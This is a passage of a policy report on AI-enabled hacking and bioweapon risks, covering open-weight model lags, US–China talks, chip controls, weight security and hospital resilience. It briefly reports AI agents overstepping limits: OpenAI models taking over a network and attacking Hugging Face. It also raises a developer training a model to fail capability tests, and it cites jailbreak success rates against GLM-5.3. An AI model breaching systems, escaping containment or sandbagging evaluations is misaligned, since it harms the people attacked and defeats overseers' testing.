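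Those prices are for models that somebody else hosts and can monitor. An attacker who wants privacy needs his own hardware. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it takes up 320 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. A gang with money can buy or rent suitable machines, but a small cell might find this harder, and renting leaves a payment record.

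Skill matters more, though AI reduces how much an attacker needs. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, which already has its own brokers, payment systems and weapons markets. He expects things to change when a criminal can manage a team of hacking agents on private machines that no AI company monitors. If he is right, tests that measure one task at a time will understate how much an organised gang gains from AI.

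Attackers can also make up for a weaker model by spending more. Lyptus measured hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and 10.5 hours with ten million. This measure has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the bigger budget equalled about ten months of progress, which is longer than the lag between open-weight and closed models. But GPT-5.3 Codex is a closed model, and open-weight models may gain less from a bigger budget. GLM-5.2, for example, kept pace with a much better model for the first 11 steps of AISI's network attack and then stalled.

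### What speeds it up

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many requests and trains its own model on the answers. This copies much of the stronger model's behaviour without access to its weights, and it costs far less than discovering the same methods independently. The American agencies that accused six Chinese firms of copying in September were describing distillation campaigns.

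Nobody has published a good estimate of how much distillation shortens the lag. The Decoder suggests that distillation may even explain why Kimi K3 trails so far behind on exploits. One plausible reason is that closed models usually refuse to write exploits for strangers, so a model trained on their answers has few exploits to learn from. If so, safeguards on a closed model would make its most dangerous skills harder to copy as well as harder to misuse.

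But a company can teach a model those skills without copying anyone. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise on cyber tasks in controlled environments. Any company with enough chips and expertise could do the same, even if protection against distillation and theft were perfect.

Theft of the weights is the fastest route, since it gives the thief the closed model itself and eliminates the lag. A file the size of GLM-5.3 would take about 43 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit connection, and a leading closed model, if it were ten times larger, would take about seven hours. The thief would still need machines to run it, so a state's intelligence service is a more likely thief than a small cell, at least at first. The published lags would not reflect such a theft, because Epoch AI and AISI measure only models they can test. Those lags show when a capability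 becomes available to everyone, but a few actors may get it sooner.

An attacker doesn't have to retrain an open-weight model if its safeguards are weak. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

### Six months of talks

Bessent announced his protocol on 14 May 2026, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen just over six months later, on 19 November. That interval is within the range AISI measured for the cyber lag. During it, the two governments agreed to create a channel, while Chinese companies released three increasingly capable open-weight models.

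| Date in 2026 | Diplomacy | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, the first model to finish AISI's 32-step attack |
| 14 May | Bessent announces a protocol | |
| June | | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 |
| Late July | | Moonshot's deadline for releasing Kimi K3, which finished the attack once in ten attempts |
| About the end of August | | Z.ai releases the weights of GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits |
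| 25 September | The White House publishes the plan for an incident channel | |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | |
| 1 December | | AISI reports that two OpenAI models have taken over Zero Energy |

If the protocol was meant to keep abilities like Mythos Preview's away from non-state actors, it had about three and a half months to work. By the time the two presidents met in Shenzhen, anyone had been able to run GLM-5.3 for nearly three months.

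The comparison is a little unfair to the diplomats, who don't have to negotiate a new agreement for every model. Once a standing rule exists, officials only have to test each new model and act on the result before its weights come out. The joint test of Kimi K3 suggests that they can test quickly enough. Moonshot opened access to the model on 16 July and planned to release the weights by the 27th, and the American and British institutes published preliminary results on the 23rd. But neither institute had any say over the release, and Moonshot went ahead, as TechInformed confirms. CAISI published its assessment of another model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out.

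Lawfare published an argument that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should prepare for everyone to have one on their desk. The measurements support this for any particular level of hacking ability, but they don't show that delay is useless. During the months when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

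Defenders still need time to fix a flaw after finding it, and the organisations that need the most time tend to act slowly. Papadatos of SaferAI, a research organisation, told The Next Web in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can. Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, against OpenAI's agents in July, though its many AI engineers made it unusually well equipped to do so.

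Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. If Trump and Xi relaunch the May proposal in Miami this December and their officials again need six months to reach the next meeting, that meeting will be in June 2027, when open-weight models may already have that ability.

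## What a defence would require

If open-weight models match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, hospitals will have to cope with attacks that use them, whatever Trump and Xi agree in Miami. Governments can still slow the spread of dangerous models, make it harder for attackers to find a country that will shelter them, and get software fixes to hospitals sooner. The United States and China have the most influence over the spread of models and less over other countries' police, while fixing an American hospital's software requires hardly any help from China.

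### Chips

Few companies can make the best AI chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines needed to make them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary. China is building its own supply chain, but for now a few governments can find out where most of the chips go.

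Hendrycks and colleagues would require sellers of advanced chips to obtain a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check the chips against the declared list, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the sites between visits. Inspectors would also confirm the disposal of old chips, since a dealer could otherwise declare working chips broken and sell them.

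The chips themselves could help by switching off in the wrong country. A chip can estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres from the time that signals take to travel between it and several known points. However, each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can fake the location, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains. Inspections could begin at once, but a secure on-chip system would probably take two to five years to develop, by an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

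Controls on chips work best against a state or company that wants to train a leading model, which takes many thousands of chips. They do much less against a gang that downloads a finished model. Even the very strict draft treaty would let anyone keep a cluster of up to 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. GLM-5.3's 320 gigabytes would completely fill the memory of four H100s, so an attacker would more likely use a standard server with eight, which is half the limit.

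The table uses Scher and colleagues' 2025 price for 16 chips, about $500,000, and their judgement of what governments could find.

| Number of H100 chips | Rough cost of the chips | How easily governments could find them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (enough to run GLM-5.3) | $250,000 | The draft treaty would not require anyone to look |
| 16 (the draft treaty's limit) | $500,000 | With difficulty |
| 10,000 | $310 million | Intelligence services could probably find them |
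| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | Easily |

Existing American chip controls have a mixed record. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, of illegally acquiring Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. If he is right, the controls failed to stop a well-known company, though they may still have made chips scarcer and more expensive for it.

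A fixed limit also weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that 16 H100 chips would take about two years to reach. If methods kept improving at that rate, in a little over four years the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about a week. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better methods as well, which they concede is normally a bad idea. Governments could instead keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to monitor smaller clusters, which are harder to find and more often belong to universities and ordinary businesses.

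China has its own reason to be wary, because the system that would keep chips from terrorists would also keep them from Chinese companies. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that if the United States treats chips like fissile material, China will do the same, but their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that illegally sends licensed chips to China. A joint scheme would have a better chance if it covered only buyers whom both governments want to stop, and left their trade restrictions on each other to separate talks.

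### Guarding the weights

A developer has to protect a model's weights from hackers and its own employees. Hendrycks and colleagues think companies can do this well enough to stop a well-resourced terrorist group, though not a superpower. Companies would give access only to staff who need it. The government would let companies vet employees more thoroughly than American law now allows. It would also warn them about hackers' methods and about people other developers had fired for being serious security risks.

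An insider who isn't a spy might still publish a model's weights on principle, because some people in the industry believe that everyone should have access to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think that publishing a model that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than having a rival superpower steal it. An intelligence service has good reason to keep a stolen model to itself, whereas terrorists can download a published one.

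Each company can start protecting its AI systems from theft without waiting for a treaty, and each country is safer if the other's companies do the same. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this security works, because companies have little reason to publicise attempted thefts.

The main objection, described earlier, is that a state that steals a model might then lose it to terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this risk partly because Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and the companies could hardly exclude them all. The two governments could reduce the risk a little by telling each other what minimum security they require of their developers, without revealing how any company meets the standard.

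### A limit on what companies may publish

Good security achieves little if the developer then publishes the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists, citing the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. A ban would mainly hinder small groups, which could not train such a model and would struggle to steal one. It could begin with just the United States, China and the few other countries with a strong open-weight developer, such as France, where Mistral is based.

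The members would need to agree on when a model had crossed the threshold. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) explain why this is hard in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals. Testing is still an immature science, and a small change in the wording of a question can change a model's score a lot. A high score for a dangerous skill does not prove that a model is dangerous, though a low score suggests that it is safe.

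Righetti, a researcher they cite, suggests designing tests that would convince anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. The laboratory trial with novices described earlier was a safe version of such a trial, but developers had released much better models by the time its results appeared. A rule that took effect only after such proof would always come too late for the newest models.

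Miotti and Wasil, whose proposals Scholefield and colleagues also review, would instead make developers show that a model is safe. This avoids the delay, but a small company might never be able to prove enough to publish anything. Most proposals avoid this problem by limiting the computation used in training, which inspectors can at least measure. The main limits proposed for international agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, so the drafters are far from agreeing on how much computation a dangerous model needs.

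Hacking would be a more practical place to start than biology. For example, the governments could agree to delay the release of any model that completes AISI's 32-step network attack in at least half of its attempts. That threshold would be arbitrary. A developer might also train its model to fail the test, so the testers would have to keep changing the network. But they could get a result quickly, as the American and British institutes did with Kimi K3.

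### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also let defenders use a dangerous model first. In April 2026 Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations used Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the project included 150 organisations in 15 countries by July. No Chinese institution took part, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

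This staged access works against anyone who depends on a closed model, including most criminals and terrorists. A single company can arrange it without a treaty. The evidence for it is fairly good, because defenders with early access found the more than 10,000 flaws mentioned earlier. But organisations outside the project could not use the model to search their own systems.

In June the US government tried a much cruder version. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against hacking and biology requests. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring an export licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or the more capable Mythos 5. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that Anthropic withdrew both models because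 screening every user was too complicated. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with more safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American institutions.

For nearly three weeks, the order kept Fable 5 from foreign attackers, but also from foreign hospitals and security firms. French President Emmanuel Macron warned at the G7 summit that if the United States could switch off AI overnight, that would damage both American AI companies and the economies that depend on them.

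Restrictions like these may also send customers to open-weight models, which no government can switch off. Dawn reports that the restrictions increased interest in such models, especially Chinese ones. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. The order came only in mid-June, so it can't explain most of that fall, and lower prices are a more likely cause. Still, a security firm that has lost access to a model once has good reason to keep an open-weight one as a backup.

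Governments could limit this damage by publishing their rules in advance and giving foreign defenders access from the start. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest checking who a customer is and why they need the model, so that a virologist with a legitimate project could use features that an anonymous account could not. A company would have to check the person making the request as well as the account holder. Otherwise, people could use a model through someone else's account, as virologists did with American models through the covert platform.

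### The dispute over open-weight models

All these measures are much less useful if another company releases the weights of an equally capable model, yet both governments favour open-weight release. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 said open models have "geostrategic value", and MacCarthy and Schonander note that the United States does not restrict American open models. On 4 August 2026, White House officials told leading American companies that Chinese open-weight models would not have to go through the administration's new testing programme, according to The Straits Times. The programme is voluntary even for closed models.

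American officials and companies disagree about this policy. Some officials have considered restrictions, but Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that regulation would strangle innovation and "would be obsolete 48 hours after" it was complete. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argues that open models improve security and help AI develop. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants mandatory government reviews for open and closed models alike. Both executives have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic competes with the companies that make them.

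China's policy on open-weight models is less settled than its public support for open source suggests. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the same speech called for AI to be secure and controllable, and that China's rules on generative AI give development and security equal weight. He concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance them. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models as capable as Mythos are risky, China will not want them to be open either. Z.ai's decision to hold back GLM-5.3 is consistent with that view, though the delay was only two weeks.

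Even some strong supporters of open models accept limits on publishing them. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting American laboratories cooperate against theft without breaking antitrust law. In return, they would regularly publish capable models once these had passed independent risk evaluations. The institute wants an American alternative to Chinese models, which independent testers have found much easier to manipulate. Such an alternative would help a hospital choosing a model for its own use, but it would do little against an attacker, who can strip the safeguards from an American model too. The disagreement is therefore about which models are too dangerous to publish, who decides, and whether a developer must wait for that decision.

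In the United States, courts might also have to decide whether publishing a model's weights is a form of speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says this is unclear and recommends including free-speech protections in any licensing system anyway. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still be useful after a developer has published a model, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips and rented computing power are the obvious candidates, because the weights themselves can no longer be controlled.

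MacCarthy and Schonander warn that if Washington pressed Beijing to restrict open models, China would see it as a backdoor way to hold back its AI industry. Almost all Chinese models are open, and China relies on this openness to spread them at home and abroad. Washington would also be demanding a restriction that it does not impose on American companies. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the two countries work together on making open models safer, for example by finding safeguards that survive when someone alters the weights. Nobody yet knows how to build such safeguards, so this work is unlikely to affect next year's models.

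A waiting period would restrict China less than a ban. Each government could require its own developers to submit their best hacking models for testing and then wait, say, three months before publishing the weights. Chinese and American hospitals would gain the same time to prepare. Open-weight developers could object that closed competitors would be selling their models in the meantime. To be fair, the governments would have to restrict equally capable closed models to trusted defenders for those three months. Trump might resist even this. The Straits Times reports that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead.

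### Bringing in other countries

A developer might avoid the waiting period by moving to a third country, and gangs can already choose where to live. The UN Security Council could partly address this with a resolution modelled on Resolution 1540, requiring every state to punish people who supply dangerous models to terrorists. A duty to investigate would probably be more useful. Any government that received a credible report of an attack from its territory might have to preserve the server records within a day and hand over its findings within a week. This would also cover proxies working from a third country, whom a promise between the United States and China would not cover.

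Enforcement would be weak, as it is for Resolution 1540, but deadlines would make it obvious when a government had not cooperated, and other countries could then penalise it. Russia could veto such a resolution to protect the gangs it tolerates. If it did, willing countries could adopt the same duty among themselves and make it a condition for buying advanced chips.

Some governments would miss the deadlines because they have nobody who can analyse a server log. Money and training might solve that problem, but threats would not. Richer countries could pay for investigators and equipment wherever a government wants them, much as the Nunn–Lugar programme did for nuclear security. This would also make it easier to tell whether a government is unable or unwilling to act, since one that still does nothing after receiving help is probably unwilling. A repressive government might use the equipment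 against journalists, but donors could reduce this risk by sending joint investigation teams instead of surveillance tools.

Governments that shelter attackers on purpose need a reason to stop. Other countries can freeze the money of the people who launder ransoms, refuse visas to officials, or withhold chips. These measures have the most effect on countries that want foreign investment and data centres. They have much less effect on North Korea, where China has more influence than the United States.

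### How treaty designs treat outsiders

The most detailed treaty designs mainly concern states that might build artificial superintelligence, but they must also account for countries that refuse to join. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition and press all other countries to join it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that NATO's members and China sign, while some countries with a weaker but significant ability to develop AI stay out.

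| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the agreement | An executive council, at first only the United States and China | The members, with a new organisation to propose when to relax the limits |
| Treatment of outsiders | No AI chips; surveillance; sanctions, and sabotage or military action as a last resort | Pressure to join, but no assumption that it will work |
| If an outsider starts to catch up | Members may act to stop it | A member may leave the agreement |
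| Leaving | 12 months' notice, and the country gives up its large chip clusters | 4 months' notice, in extraordinary circumstances |
| Duration | Unlimited | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension |

Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about that long. If an outsider began building one, members would need to be out of the agreement in time to stay ahead. Without the threat from outsiders, Finke would not recommend a withdrawal clause.

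An outside threat has ended an agreement between two great powers before. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which it and the Soviet Union had limited their missile defences. President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented the country from protecting itself against future missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. Those actors were not parties to the treaty, and none of them had fired such a missile at the United States by the time it left.

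Spoilers might also try to keep an agreement in force. Finke considers relaxing the limits on AI if there are few harmful incidents, but notes that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents deliberately.

Neither design would do much about the gang in the New Mexico example. The draft treaty allows people to keep using today's models, so a gang running GLM-5.3 on one server would stay within its limits on chips and training. Research on verification has a similar gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that the likely cheats are well-resourced states, and they leave less capable adversaries to future work. It makes sense to study states first, because their cheating could do the most damage to a treaty, but inspectors looking for thousands of chips will not notice a gang that has only eight.

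Other countries would have good reason to object to the draft treaty. The two powers could amend it between themselves and ignore everyone else's suggestions. They would also review whether an attack on an outsider's data centre was justified, even if one of them had carried it out. Scher and colleagues reply that the council reflects who leads in AI and could admit more members, and that countries that join the treaty would keep access to chips. They also think that superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. The reply has some force for people who share that fear, but it does not justify giving two countries the same powers to deal with ransomware, where police cooperation among many countries matters far more than the threat of an air strike.

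China might accept an equal seat on such a council more readily than American rules. *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that China complained about "restrictions and pressure" at the Geneva talks. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would cost the United States its lead in AI, which is one reason American leaders are unlikely to sign it. An agreement limited to criminals and terrorists would be less of a threat to either side's position. To reassure China, the United States would have to show that it was not using the agreement to slow Chinese companies down.

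### Preparing the victims

Resilience works against gangs, spies, terrorists and runaway agents alike. A hospital, for example, can restore its records from a backup without knowing who destroyed them. Each country can also build most of its resilience alone. Scher and colleagues object that resilience isn't enough. Some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defenders could eventually win, as they might in cybersecurity, attackers may have capable AI before everyone has secured their systems.

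How long attackers have that advantage depends partly on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose that defenders get a new model five months before an equally capable open-weight model appears, and that they need two months to find and fix a flaw. A hospital that installs the fix a month later is protected two months before the open-weight model appears, while one that takes six months to install it is exposed for three months.

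| Change | How long the slow hospital is exposed |
|---|---|
| None | 3 months |
| A three-month waiting period for open-weight models | None |
| The hospital installs fixes in three months instead of six | None |

The waiting period would protect every slow hospital at once, but the United States would need Chinese companies to observe it. The United States could speed up its own hospitals without anyone else's agreement. The figures here are invented. Real hospitals have many flaws to fix, so neither measure would work perfectly, and doing both would leave some margin for error.

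Hospitals often delay software updates for good reasons. An update can interrupt care or stop an old scanner from working, and a small hospital may have no security staff to test it first, so telling it to hurry achieves little. A government could pay for a shared team to test updates and monitor networks for many small hospitals and water companies, and for backups that intruders cannot reach from the main network. It could also require the makers of medical equipment to keep supplying fixes.

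Staff also need to be able to work without computers, which they can practise using paper records. Neighbouring hospitals can agree in advance who will take whose patients. WannaCry is good evidence for fast patching, and Albuquerque's other hospitals showed the value of spare capacity. The main obstacle is money, because the benefits of preparation are hard to see in a year without an attack. But the same backups and paper procedures are useful in a power cut or after a failed software update.

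Biological attacks are harder to undo, so they are worth interrupting before anyone falls ill. Someone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic sequence will usually need to buy pieces of DNA. Suppliers can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, and refuse suspicious orders. This could stop a terrorist or an AI agent with a stolen credit card, whichever AI model helped to plan the attack.

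Screening is only as good as the least careful supplier. In a test reported in 2024, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. AI can also redesign a toxin so that its sequence no longer resembles known ones. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that such designs had got past screening software, and that an improved version caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

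Governments could require DNA suppliers to screen orders, and could use decoy orders to check that they do. Customers could still order from a country without such a law, or buy a machine to make DNA in their own laboratory. The law would therefore have to cover the machines too, and it would work better if many countries passed it. The United States and China could make a good start, since some of the largest suppliers are American or Chinese.

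If an attacker gets past these checks, early detection can still save many lives. If infections double every three days, health officials who discover the outbreak 15 days sooner will face about a thirtieth as many cases. They can look for unfamiliar pathogens in sewage, aircraft wastewater and samples from hospital patients. Detection does little good without tests, masks and staff to respond, so governments have to pay for those too. Natural outbreaks are common enough that the money would be useful even if nobody attacked.

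### What two rivals could do together

Washington and Beijing can cooperate most easily on things that the recipient can check, such as software repairs. Chinese and American hospitals use much of the same open-source software, and engineers in either country can read a proposed change and test it before installing it. The two governments could together pay for repairs to the most widely used programs and publish each repair to everyone at the same time.

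Sharing a flaw before anyone has fixed it would be much riskier. Since 2021 China has required technology suppliers to report newly discovered flaws to the government within two days, and American researchers suspect that its intelligence services use the reports. The US National Security Agency knew about the flaw behind WannaCry for years before it told Microsoft. Even a published repair helps attackers, who can study the change to work out what was wrong. The governments would therefore need to publish repairs and help hospitals install them quickly.

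They could share methods for testing AI models on similar terms, because each side can try a method on its own models to see whether it works. MacCarthy and Schonander would begin with a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could disable critical infrastructure. They would also include techniques for keeping AI agents inside a test environment, which might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

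They want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, because the mismatch between the two teams in Geneva let the discussion drift into politics and trade.

DNA screening would be simple to verify. The two governments could agree on a list of organisms that every supplier must screen for. Each would test its own suppliers and publish the results, and either could check the other's claims by placing harmless decoy orders with the other's suppliers. These checks would reveal nothing about military research or the latest AI models.

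Covid-19 showed the value and the limits of sharing information about outbreaks. In January 2020 a team in Shanghai published the genome of the new coronavirus. Laboratories abroad began designing tests and vaccines almost immediately, without having to trust the Chinese government. But the team had published without official permission, and the authorities closed its laboratory the next day. The two governments could promise to release such sequences within a set number of days. Each would still be wise to test the wastewater from arriving aircraft, in case the other does not report an outbreak.
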